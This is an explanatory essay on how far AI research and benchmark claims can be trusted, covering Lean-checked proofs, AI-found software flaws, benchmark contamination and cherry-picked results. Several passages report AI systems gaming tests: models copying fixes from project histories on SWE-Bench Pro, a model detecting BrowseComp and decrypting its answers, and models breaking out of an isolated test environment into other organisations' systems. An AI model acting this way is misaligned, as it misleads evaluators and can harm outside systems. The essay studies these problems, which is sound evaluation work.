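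Mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. The work that followed resembled that on copper oxide superconductors more than that on cold fusion. Within a day another mathematician, Gallagher, had an infinite family of counterexamples, and within four days Speyer had explained the geometry behind the first one. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, then gave a general method for building them in every dimension above two, though the two-dimensional case is still open.

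### How a proof checker works

Most new theorems take far more than a page of arithmetic to check. Human referees may need months and sometimes miss errors. A proof assistant such as Lean lets a computer check proofs. Someone writes the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps.

For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, then rewrites 2m + 2n as 2(m + n). Lean's kernel accepts this step because Lean already has the distributive law. If the writer claims instead that the sum is always a multiple of four, no rule supplies the missing step and the kernel rejects the file. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the code, and however confident the accompanying text sounds.

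In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the Lean language. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's first version of the proof, in 1993, contained a gap that took him a year to repair. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean version in 11 days, following a simplified form of the published proof. It has 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally told the agents what to do first, but Anthropic reports that no person wrote any of the mathematics, or any Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem.

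Lean accepted the proof using only its three standard axioms. The choice of axioms matters because Lean can also accept a bogus proof. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean also marked as a proof of the theorem. The code exploited a bug in how Lean handled text strings. Running it one way gave an empty string and running it another way gave a non-empty one, which is a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel itself was sound, because the fake proof worked only by adding an axiom that Lean's compiler can be trusted. Anyone who used Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one.

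Passing a checker also doesn't establish that the checked statement is the one people care about. This was a concern with the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic settled on 2 December 2026. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics. Claude answered no in a five-page paper that constructs a transformation that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero point and the whole space.

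Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer to the invariant subspace problem in January 2013 and withdrew it after someone found a gap within days. Readers could rerun the check of the new result themselves. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes a rebuild of the proof on a separate machine, which three checking programs accepted. The auditors also traced every definition in the formal statement back to its basic parts to make sure it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the answer is no for a broader class of spaces, so a proof about those would not have been new. As a control, the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the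 statement, which makes it false, and Lean rejected the proof.

Everyone who downloads the Lean files has exactly the same proof, so they can replicate the result in a way that isn't possible in physics. Cold fusion's critics, for example, could never be sure that they had the right palladium.

### Could the answers have leaked?

Benchmark answers are written before the model takes the test, so they can leak and raise its score. Nobody had an answer key for the Jacobian conjecture. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open. For the invariant subspace problem, the training data may even have favored the wrong answer, because two preprints from 2023 claimed to prove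 it.

Fermat's Last Theorem is different, because Wiles's proof has been in print since 1995 and Claude certainly had access to its ideas. Claude's formal proof is therefore evidence of long, accurate work more than of originality. There was no complete formal version to copy, and the one Claude wrote is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics it builds on.

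A proof can contain old ideas even if no solution leaked. While working on the invariant subspace problem, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October on a related but easier question. Both constructions build the transformation out of blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks separate, while Claude's links copies of the same block by small disturbances, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Human mathematicians also build on each other's work. For obscure problems, the entire solution may already be in print, as it was for the Erdős problems that OpenAI announced too soon.

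### Flaws in other people's software

Security flaws are easier to appreciate than theorems, and the people who confirm them usually have no stake in the AI company. A researcher sends a program's maintainers an input that should make it misbehave. The maintainers test it, and if the flaw is real, they have to write a fix. They have good reason to reject false reports, which waste their time.

Trail of Bits found the Lean bug this way while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and a second within five days. Researchers using AI have also found flaws in programs that far more people depend on.

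Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected figures for several of these programs in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

| Program | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Credited to AI or to an AI security firm in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 27, of which 18 are corroborated |
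| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |

Contamination can't explain these numbers, since a flaw that nobody has reported has no published answer. But the flaws found with AI tend to be minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Attackers also use very few of them. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of recorded flaws rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose 10%.

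Lists of confirmed flaws also leave out the reports that maintainers rejected. In January 2026 cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's cash rewards for reporting flaws after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI. Some people have used AI to find real flaws in cURL, but many others who used it found none.

### What the successes leave out

Companies rarely announce that a model tried a problem and got nowhere. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that Claude didn't solve it. But Claude improved a longstanding result on a related question along the way, and the company might never have mentioned the attempt otherwise.

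Unreported failures do less damage here than in experimental physics. If a hundred laboratories measure heat with imperfect instruments, a few will find an excess by chance, and if only those few publish, the literature will describe an effect that doesn't exist. But Lean will not accept a false theorem just because the developer tried a thousand others first. If a company attempts 1,000 open problems and solves three, the three proofs are as good as if it had attempted only those three, though readers can't tell that the success rate was 0.3% if it doesn't report the failures. New proofs therefore show what a model can do at its best, but measuring how often it succeeds requires a test with a fixed set of problems.

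People also contribute more than the headlines suggest. In the spring and summer of 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos to find weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Willison (2026) quotes prompts in which the researchers pick the targets, reject the model's suggestions to change them and complain that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The first attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that one of its researchers had designed with colleagues at Columbia University to keep a map of what remained to be proved. Cunningham and Rush point out that even when a prompt contains no mathematics, experts may have chosen the problem, shaped the model's training or checked the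 solution.

Checking a proof can take a lot of work when nobody has formalised it. In August Alpöge announced a solution to an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, considers the paper very poorly written, according to Quanta Magazine. Until someone has worked through it, such a paper is much weaker evidence than a file that Lean can check.

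### Has discovery sped up?

If AI is as useful to researchers as these cases suggest, the total number of discoveries should be rising faster than before. This is a good test because the total also reflects failures, since hours wasted on them leave less time for other work. Cunningham and Rush checked public records up to August 2026 for a change of pace. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient methods of computing.

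The mathematical evidence was thin when Cunningham and Rush wrote. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers to the main preprint server had roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) had reported in June that papers did not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Cunningham and Rush therefore turned to five lists of important open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, which makes it harder to pick easy targets afterwards. AI had helped to solve three problems from those lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. That count is already out of date, because the Riemann hypothesis appears on three of the five lists.

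The flat record in optimisation is the hardest result to reconcile with test scores, because AI models do well on optimisation tasks in tests. Cunningham and Rush followed seven long-running measures, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. AI had contributed to two of them, but none showed a clear change in its rate of improvement. They call this "somewhat of a puzzle" and offer several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on finding security flaws than on optimisation, or these problems may suit AI less well. AI companies may also be keeping their best methods secret, since a cheaper way to train a model is worth more to a company if its rivals don't have it.

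## Could models have seen the test answers in advance?

AI models may do better on optimisation tests than in real optimisation work partly because their training data included some of the test answers. The presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in training data is called contamination, and it could mislead testers as copper sulfide did with LK-99. Several well-known benchmarks are contaminated, but the effect on scores varies widely between them.

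### How answers reach a model

Developers train language models on text and code from the web, so anyone who posts a test online risks adding it to the next model's training data. Programming tests are especially likely to end up there, because their creators usually take both problems and solutions from public software projects. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six such tests with The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, and found about 70% of the solutions in it.

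Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test private prevents only the simplest kind of leak. If researchers write a private test of genetic diagnosis from published case reports, the model may already have been trained on those reports. A prediction question tests only memory if the outcome became known before training ended. A model may also have been trained on so many similar puzzles that it can answer by recognising the pattern instead of reasoning. And a model with tools may find the answer during the test.

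Whether prior exposure spoils a test depends on what the test is meant to show. Knowing Django, a popular framework for building websites, is part of the skill if a company claims that its model can fix bugs in Django, but it inflates the score if the company claims that the model can work out unfamiliar code.

### How to detect contamination

The most direct way to check is to ask the model to recite a test item. If it supplies a distinctive detail that wasn't in the prompt, it has almost certainly seen the item before. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a model can benefit from text it can't repeat word for word.

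Researchers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token can use subtler methods to detect leaked questions. A model should assign an unusually high probability to the text of a leaked question, and a model trained on a test file may assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes several such methods and calculates limits on what they can detect. In practice they can be very weak. Wu and colleagues tried four of them on models whose training data was known, and the methods identified leaked bug fixes little better than guessing would.

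Another approach is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. One of them asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of this kind that people wrote without help from any language model. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that the new problems weren't harder.

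Some newer models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems. Models that were better at predicting the text of the old test questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the models that had apparently memorised something could solve new problems. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model, for example, was 6% less accurate on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

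The best models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because they had learned arithmetic so well that memorised answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

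Tests of short programming exercises showed larger gaps. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two such benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the exercises most like the training data and those least like it. Some of that gap may instead be because exercises that appear all over the web tend to be easier.

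The same problem affects comparisons between tasks from before and after a model's training cut-off, the date of its newest training data. A lower score on the newer tasks suggests contamination only if those tasks are no harder than the older ones.

### How SWE-bench works

Contamination is most fully documented for SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a bug that someone reported on the website GitHub and another programmer has already fixed, submitting tests along with the fix. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. It passes if the new tests, which fail on the old code, now succeed and the tests of existing features still succeed.

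In one task, Django's login code searches the database for a user even when it has no username. The original programmer added two lines that stop the code early if the username or password is missing.

Many of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon began quoting scores on it whenever they released a model.

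### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

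The most common problem was overly strict tests, which affected 35.5% of the audited tasks. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. For example, the tests for one task covered three bugs in a mathematics library, only one of which was in the description.

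The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a good model often failed them. That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 without prior knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best score OpenAI cited was 80.9%, so the benchmark had very little room left to measure progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

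OpenAI also found contamination, including in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns on each task. Given a snippet of the bug report about Django's login code, GPT-5.2 recited the condition in the original fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from a different fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a bug report and its fix from only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away in its questions, so a further model checked for hints and OpenAI's staff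 reviewed the published examples.

These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues had people reveal each bug report to a model piece by piece and note when the model supplied something they hadn't yet shown it. Every model they tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure probably includes some good guesses, since a model can often infer which file contains a bug. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time in SWE-bench projects and up to 53% in other projects. Chen and colleagues found much stronger evidence, such as lines from the fix or details of its tests, on more than 18% of the tasks.

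### How much did the leaks raise scores?

To estimate the effect, Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks by rewording the bug reports, reordering and rewriting some of the code without changing what it did, and renaming the projects' files and functions. A Django class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. A Gemini model dropped the most, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

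The disguise itself might have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.3% of them with or without it. This is a good control, though 110 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect. Even so, the drop on the old tasks isn't all due to memorised answers, because renaming everything in Django would also slow down a programmer who had used it for ten years.

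Wu and colleagues did not alter the tasks but removed those whose answers had probably leaked. They first checked whether a model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. Then they checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the training cut-off. Without the leaked tasks, the ten best results on SWE-bench Verified were up to 11.8% lower in relative terms, which would turn a score of 70% into about 62%. The drop exceeded 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours. The largest drop in overall results, up to 55.9%, was on the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark.

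The effect of the leaks on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models, so leaks can't explain why scores rose. Suppose the reported score climbed from 20% to 70% over those two years. With the leaked tasks removed, it would have climbed from 11.5% to about 66%, a slightly larger gain.

### The replacement

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which the company Scale AI had designed to resist contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) collects 1,865 longer problems from 41 projects, including 18 private projects belonging to young companies. When OpenAI ran its questioning system on the 731 public problems, it found fewer signs of memorisation, and no model could recite a complete fix.

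On the public problems, the best reported score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of them were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the total). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name another replacement.

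The agents' count left 531 sound tasks, and the engineers' left 482. If nobody could fairly pass a broken task, the highest honest score would be 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. There are several possible explanations.

- Some broken tasks were too easy. Their tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and the engineers named this as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. If the other 180 broken tasks were impossible, the ceiling would rise to 75.4%, which still leaves at least 36 passes to explain.
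- A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, for example by following the naming habits in nearby code.
- It may remember the original fix, including details that the task left out. OpenAI's own launch page for GPT-5.5 warned of evidence of memorisation on this benchmark, as Ganhotra points out.
- It may have found the fix during the test.
- The reviewers may have been too harsh on some tasks. The agents and the engineers differed by 49.

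The total score can't show which of these explanations matters most. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, other people could count how many broken tasks each model had passed.

OpenAI also had a possible motive for criticising the benchmark, because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, below the 80.3% that Anthropic reported for its model Claude Fable 5. Both figures come from a list of company-reported scores that the website Wombatech reproduced. But outsiders had found similar faults two months before OpenAI did.

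### Errors in both directions

In May the startup Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and used another AI model to judge whether each fix worked. VentureBeat reported that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong fixes 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. The two rates add up to about a third, so they appear to be shares of all attempts.

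On that reading, a model that scored 50% actually solved about 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5% of the tasks, so the benchmark's errors lowered scores more than they raised them. Thirty tasks is a small sample, the judge was an AI model, and Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark. Still, OpenAI found overly strict tests in both benchmarks, and these can only lower the score of a model that hasn't seen the answers. A sceptic who corrects scores for leaked answers should also correct them for valid solutions that the tests rejected.

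### Copying during a test

SWE-Bench Pro also gave models a way to cheat. The copies of software projects that they worked on came with a history of changes, including those made after the bug report, so models could find the correct fix there. According to Datacurve, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this, and Gemini models did it about 1% of the time.

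Artificial Analysis also found that some models had copied fixes from project histories, and in June it removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents. The Decoder reported that the index score of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, then rose from 65 to 76 points. The score rose because the model had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests.

The copying inflated scores less than these figures might suggest. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, hid the project histories, blocked access to GitHub and reran the public tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 53.4% in Anthropic's own results, and 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, compared with OpenAI's 57.7%. So the published scores of these two models did not depend on copying, and a model that copies a fix may well have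 been able to write one.

Models can also copy answers from the open web. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts online, and some of its answers have leaked into papers and blog posts that models can find by searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) discloses cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The usual remedy is to isolate the model from the internet, but Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a computer security test broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave the models an answer key.

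Copying depends on what a model does in a particular run, so a benchmark's creators can't certify in advance that its scores will be free of copying. Testers have to read the record of each run. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now gives an attempt zero if checks show that the agent looked up a published solution. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

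### What happens on new and private tests?

Defenders of AI reply that models still do well on held-out tests, which use questions that the developer never saw or that were written after training ended. One example is Datacurve's DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 programming tasks that people wrote from scratch and never submitted to the projects concerned, so no fix existed online. The agents have no internet access, and hand-written tests check the program's behavior rather than its implementation.

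GPT-5.5 solved 70% of these tasks when DeepSWE appeared in May. Its predecessor GPT-5.4 solved 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 54% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 32%. Memorised fixes can't explain those results. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, solved none. Contamination may have inflated its earlier score, or it may have failed because DeepSWE's tasks are harder. Their solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

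On METR's private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about seven hours, compared with 12 on all of METR's tasks. Seven hours is still about seven times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a year earlier.

Private tests have weaknesses too. To test a closed model, outsiders must send their questions to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, trusting developers not to train on it. Private tests can also contain patterns that a model has been trained on thousands of times. And when a company writes the private test itself, outsiders can't check the score at all. Ganhotra gives the example of an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%, with no account of what the tasks were or who had vetted them.

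Later models may have trained on the DeepSWE tasks, because Datacurve published all of them. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with tasks graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, and the version it currently uses is unpublished. It had already given private tests more weight in its general index in September, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said was to prevent gaming.

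### How much of the progress could contamination explain?

Under deliberately harsh assumptions, copying could explain about a third of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro. The assumptions are that Claude Fable 5 copied the answers to a quarter of the tasks it passed, as Opus 4.6 did in Datacurve's sample, and that it could have solved none of those tasks itself. Its score would then fall from 80.3% to about 60%, still more than two and a half times the 23.3% of eight months earlier, and 37 points of the 57-point gain would remain. The real share due to copying is probably smaller, because CAIS got nearly the same scores for earlier models after it blocked copying, and because overly strict tests push scores down.

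The answer differs between benchmarks, as does the quality of the evidence.

| Benchmark | Cleaner comparison | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | New questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Held up for the best models, fell by up to 8% for others |
| HumanEval and MBPP | Exercises least like the training data (Riddell, Ni and Cohan) | Shrank by a third or more |
| SWE-bench Verified | Leaked tasks removed (Wu and colleagues) | Mostly held up, with drops of up to 11.8% among the ten best results |
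| Multi-SWE-bench (Java) | Leaked tasks removed (Wu and colleagues) | Fell by up to 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Project histories hidden (CAIS) | Held up for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Newly written, longer tasks (Datacurve) | Vanished for Claude Haiku 4.5, but not for larger models |

When chemists grew LK-99 without copper sulfide, the drop in resistance disappeared. In this table only Haiku's score disappears, and the tasks in that comparison also became much longer. Cold fusion's critics were mostly outsiders working without the original recipe, whereas the flaws in the SWE-bench family were found by university researchers, a nonprofit, commercial rivals and OpenAI itself, which had created SWE-bench Verified and used it to promote its models.

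## Are demonstrations and headline scores cherry-picked?

Test results can mislead even when no answers have leaked, because whoever runs the tests can choose which results to publish. A company can show the best of many attempts, report the best of many versions of a model, or compare its model with a weak rival. There are documented cases of all three in AI, but they distort the results by very different amounts.

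### The best of many attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all succeed) = pᵏ

If a model has a 0.3 chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance of ten successes is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. A company could film ten attempts, publish one that worked and announce that its model can do the task, but a customer who needed ten successes in a row would almost never get them.

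The chance of at least one success in several attempts is the right figure for someone who can easily recognise a success, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, or who needs only one, such as a burglar trying a lock. For someone who will ask once and can't check the answer, the right figure is p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute reported all ten of Claude Mythos Preview's attempts to take over the institute's simulated network, so readers could estimate p.

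The formulas fail if the attempts aren't independent. A model that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven also has an average success rate of 30%. Retrying doesn't help it, so on a randomly chosen task its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is still 30%, and so is its chance of ten successes. Real models are somewhere between this case and full independence, so you can't tell from an average score how much a company could gain by retrying.

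### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. The video had 1.6 million views when BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google had given Gemini still images and typed prompts rather than voice or video.

In one scene, Gemini seemed to follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups, but Google had told it where the ball started and shown it pictures of the cups being swapped. In another, the demonstrator put down a map and asked for an idea for a game, and Gemini seemed to invent one about guessing countries. The real prompt included an explanation of the game and examples of a right and a wrong guess.

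Google disclosed some of this from the start. It noted in the video's description that it had sped up the responses, and it showed the real prompts in a blog post published at the same time. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" on the grounds that the prompts and responses were genuine. But people who saw only the video would have credited Gemini with abilities that Google hadn't demonstrated.

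The Gemini video was misleading about what the model could do in 2023, but what it showed was possible. In December 2024 Google and OpenAI both released products that respond to live speech and video, so customers could try this themselves.

### The best of 27 models

Companies can also be selective about which version of a model they test. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other:

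P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes, and one with an 11-point lead should win a little under 52%.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, which puzzled users who had tried it and preferred lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that users didn't have. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

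In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that a few developers privately tested many unreleased versions on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March, while no academic laboratory tested any.

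This helps a developer even if all 27 versions are equally good. Each measured score differs from the true score by a random error, whose typical size is called the standard error. A score has about a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 versions gets such a score is nearly one half, from the formula for at least one success with p = 0.023 and k = 27. On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true score.

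After 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a model's leaderboard score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 versions would therefore gain about 13 points by luck, and the best of 1,000 only about 20. That can reorder the top of a leaderboard, but it can't explain improvements many times larger than the measurement error, such as the growth in METR's time horizons.

Real versions differ in quality, so a developer can gain more than this by choosing among them. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations suggested bigger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about the size. One passage gives about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

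In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

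LMArena's figure of 11 points is close to what the standard error implies, so LMArena is probably right that luck adds little. But the overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the top score is exploiting that error. LMArena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if users then get that model, which they didn't with Maverick, and if the votes reward something users need. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the test doesn't represent the leaderboard because it uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the site.

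The operator, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that wants its score listed early must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules address both lucky scores and cases like Maverick's. But developers may still test many versions and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

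### One machine-written paper in three

The dispute over whether AI can do research by itself also involves selection. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic partners. It uses language models to think of an idea in machine learning, run the experiments and write the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop, whose reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low.

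The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and Salzberg called one acceptance out of three "not at all impressive". The arithmetic supports him. At least one of three typical papers would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and even if each paper had only a 20% chance, at least one would get in about half the time. But three papers are too few to tell whether the machine's papers were worse than average, since three typical papers would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

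The three were not a random sample of the system's work either. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, explains that the team chose three of about 40 ideas the system proposed. The team then ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best paper from each.

The team defends the filtering by saying it wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed peer review, not how often it could. Lu and colleagues add that without filtering, the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a greater total cost. Nobody edited the text or the code. The team reported the 70% acceptance rate in its abstract, arranged in advance to withdraw any accepted paper, and judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. Sakana AI points out that the successful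 paper outscored 55% of those written by people.

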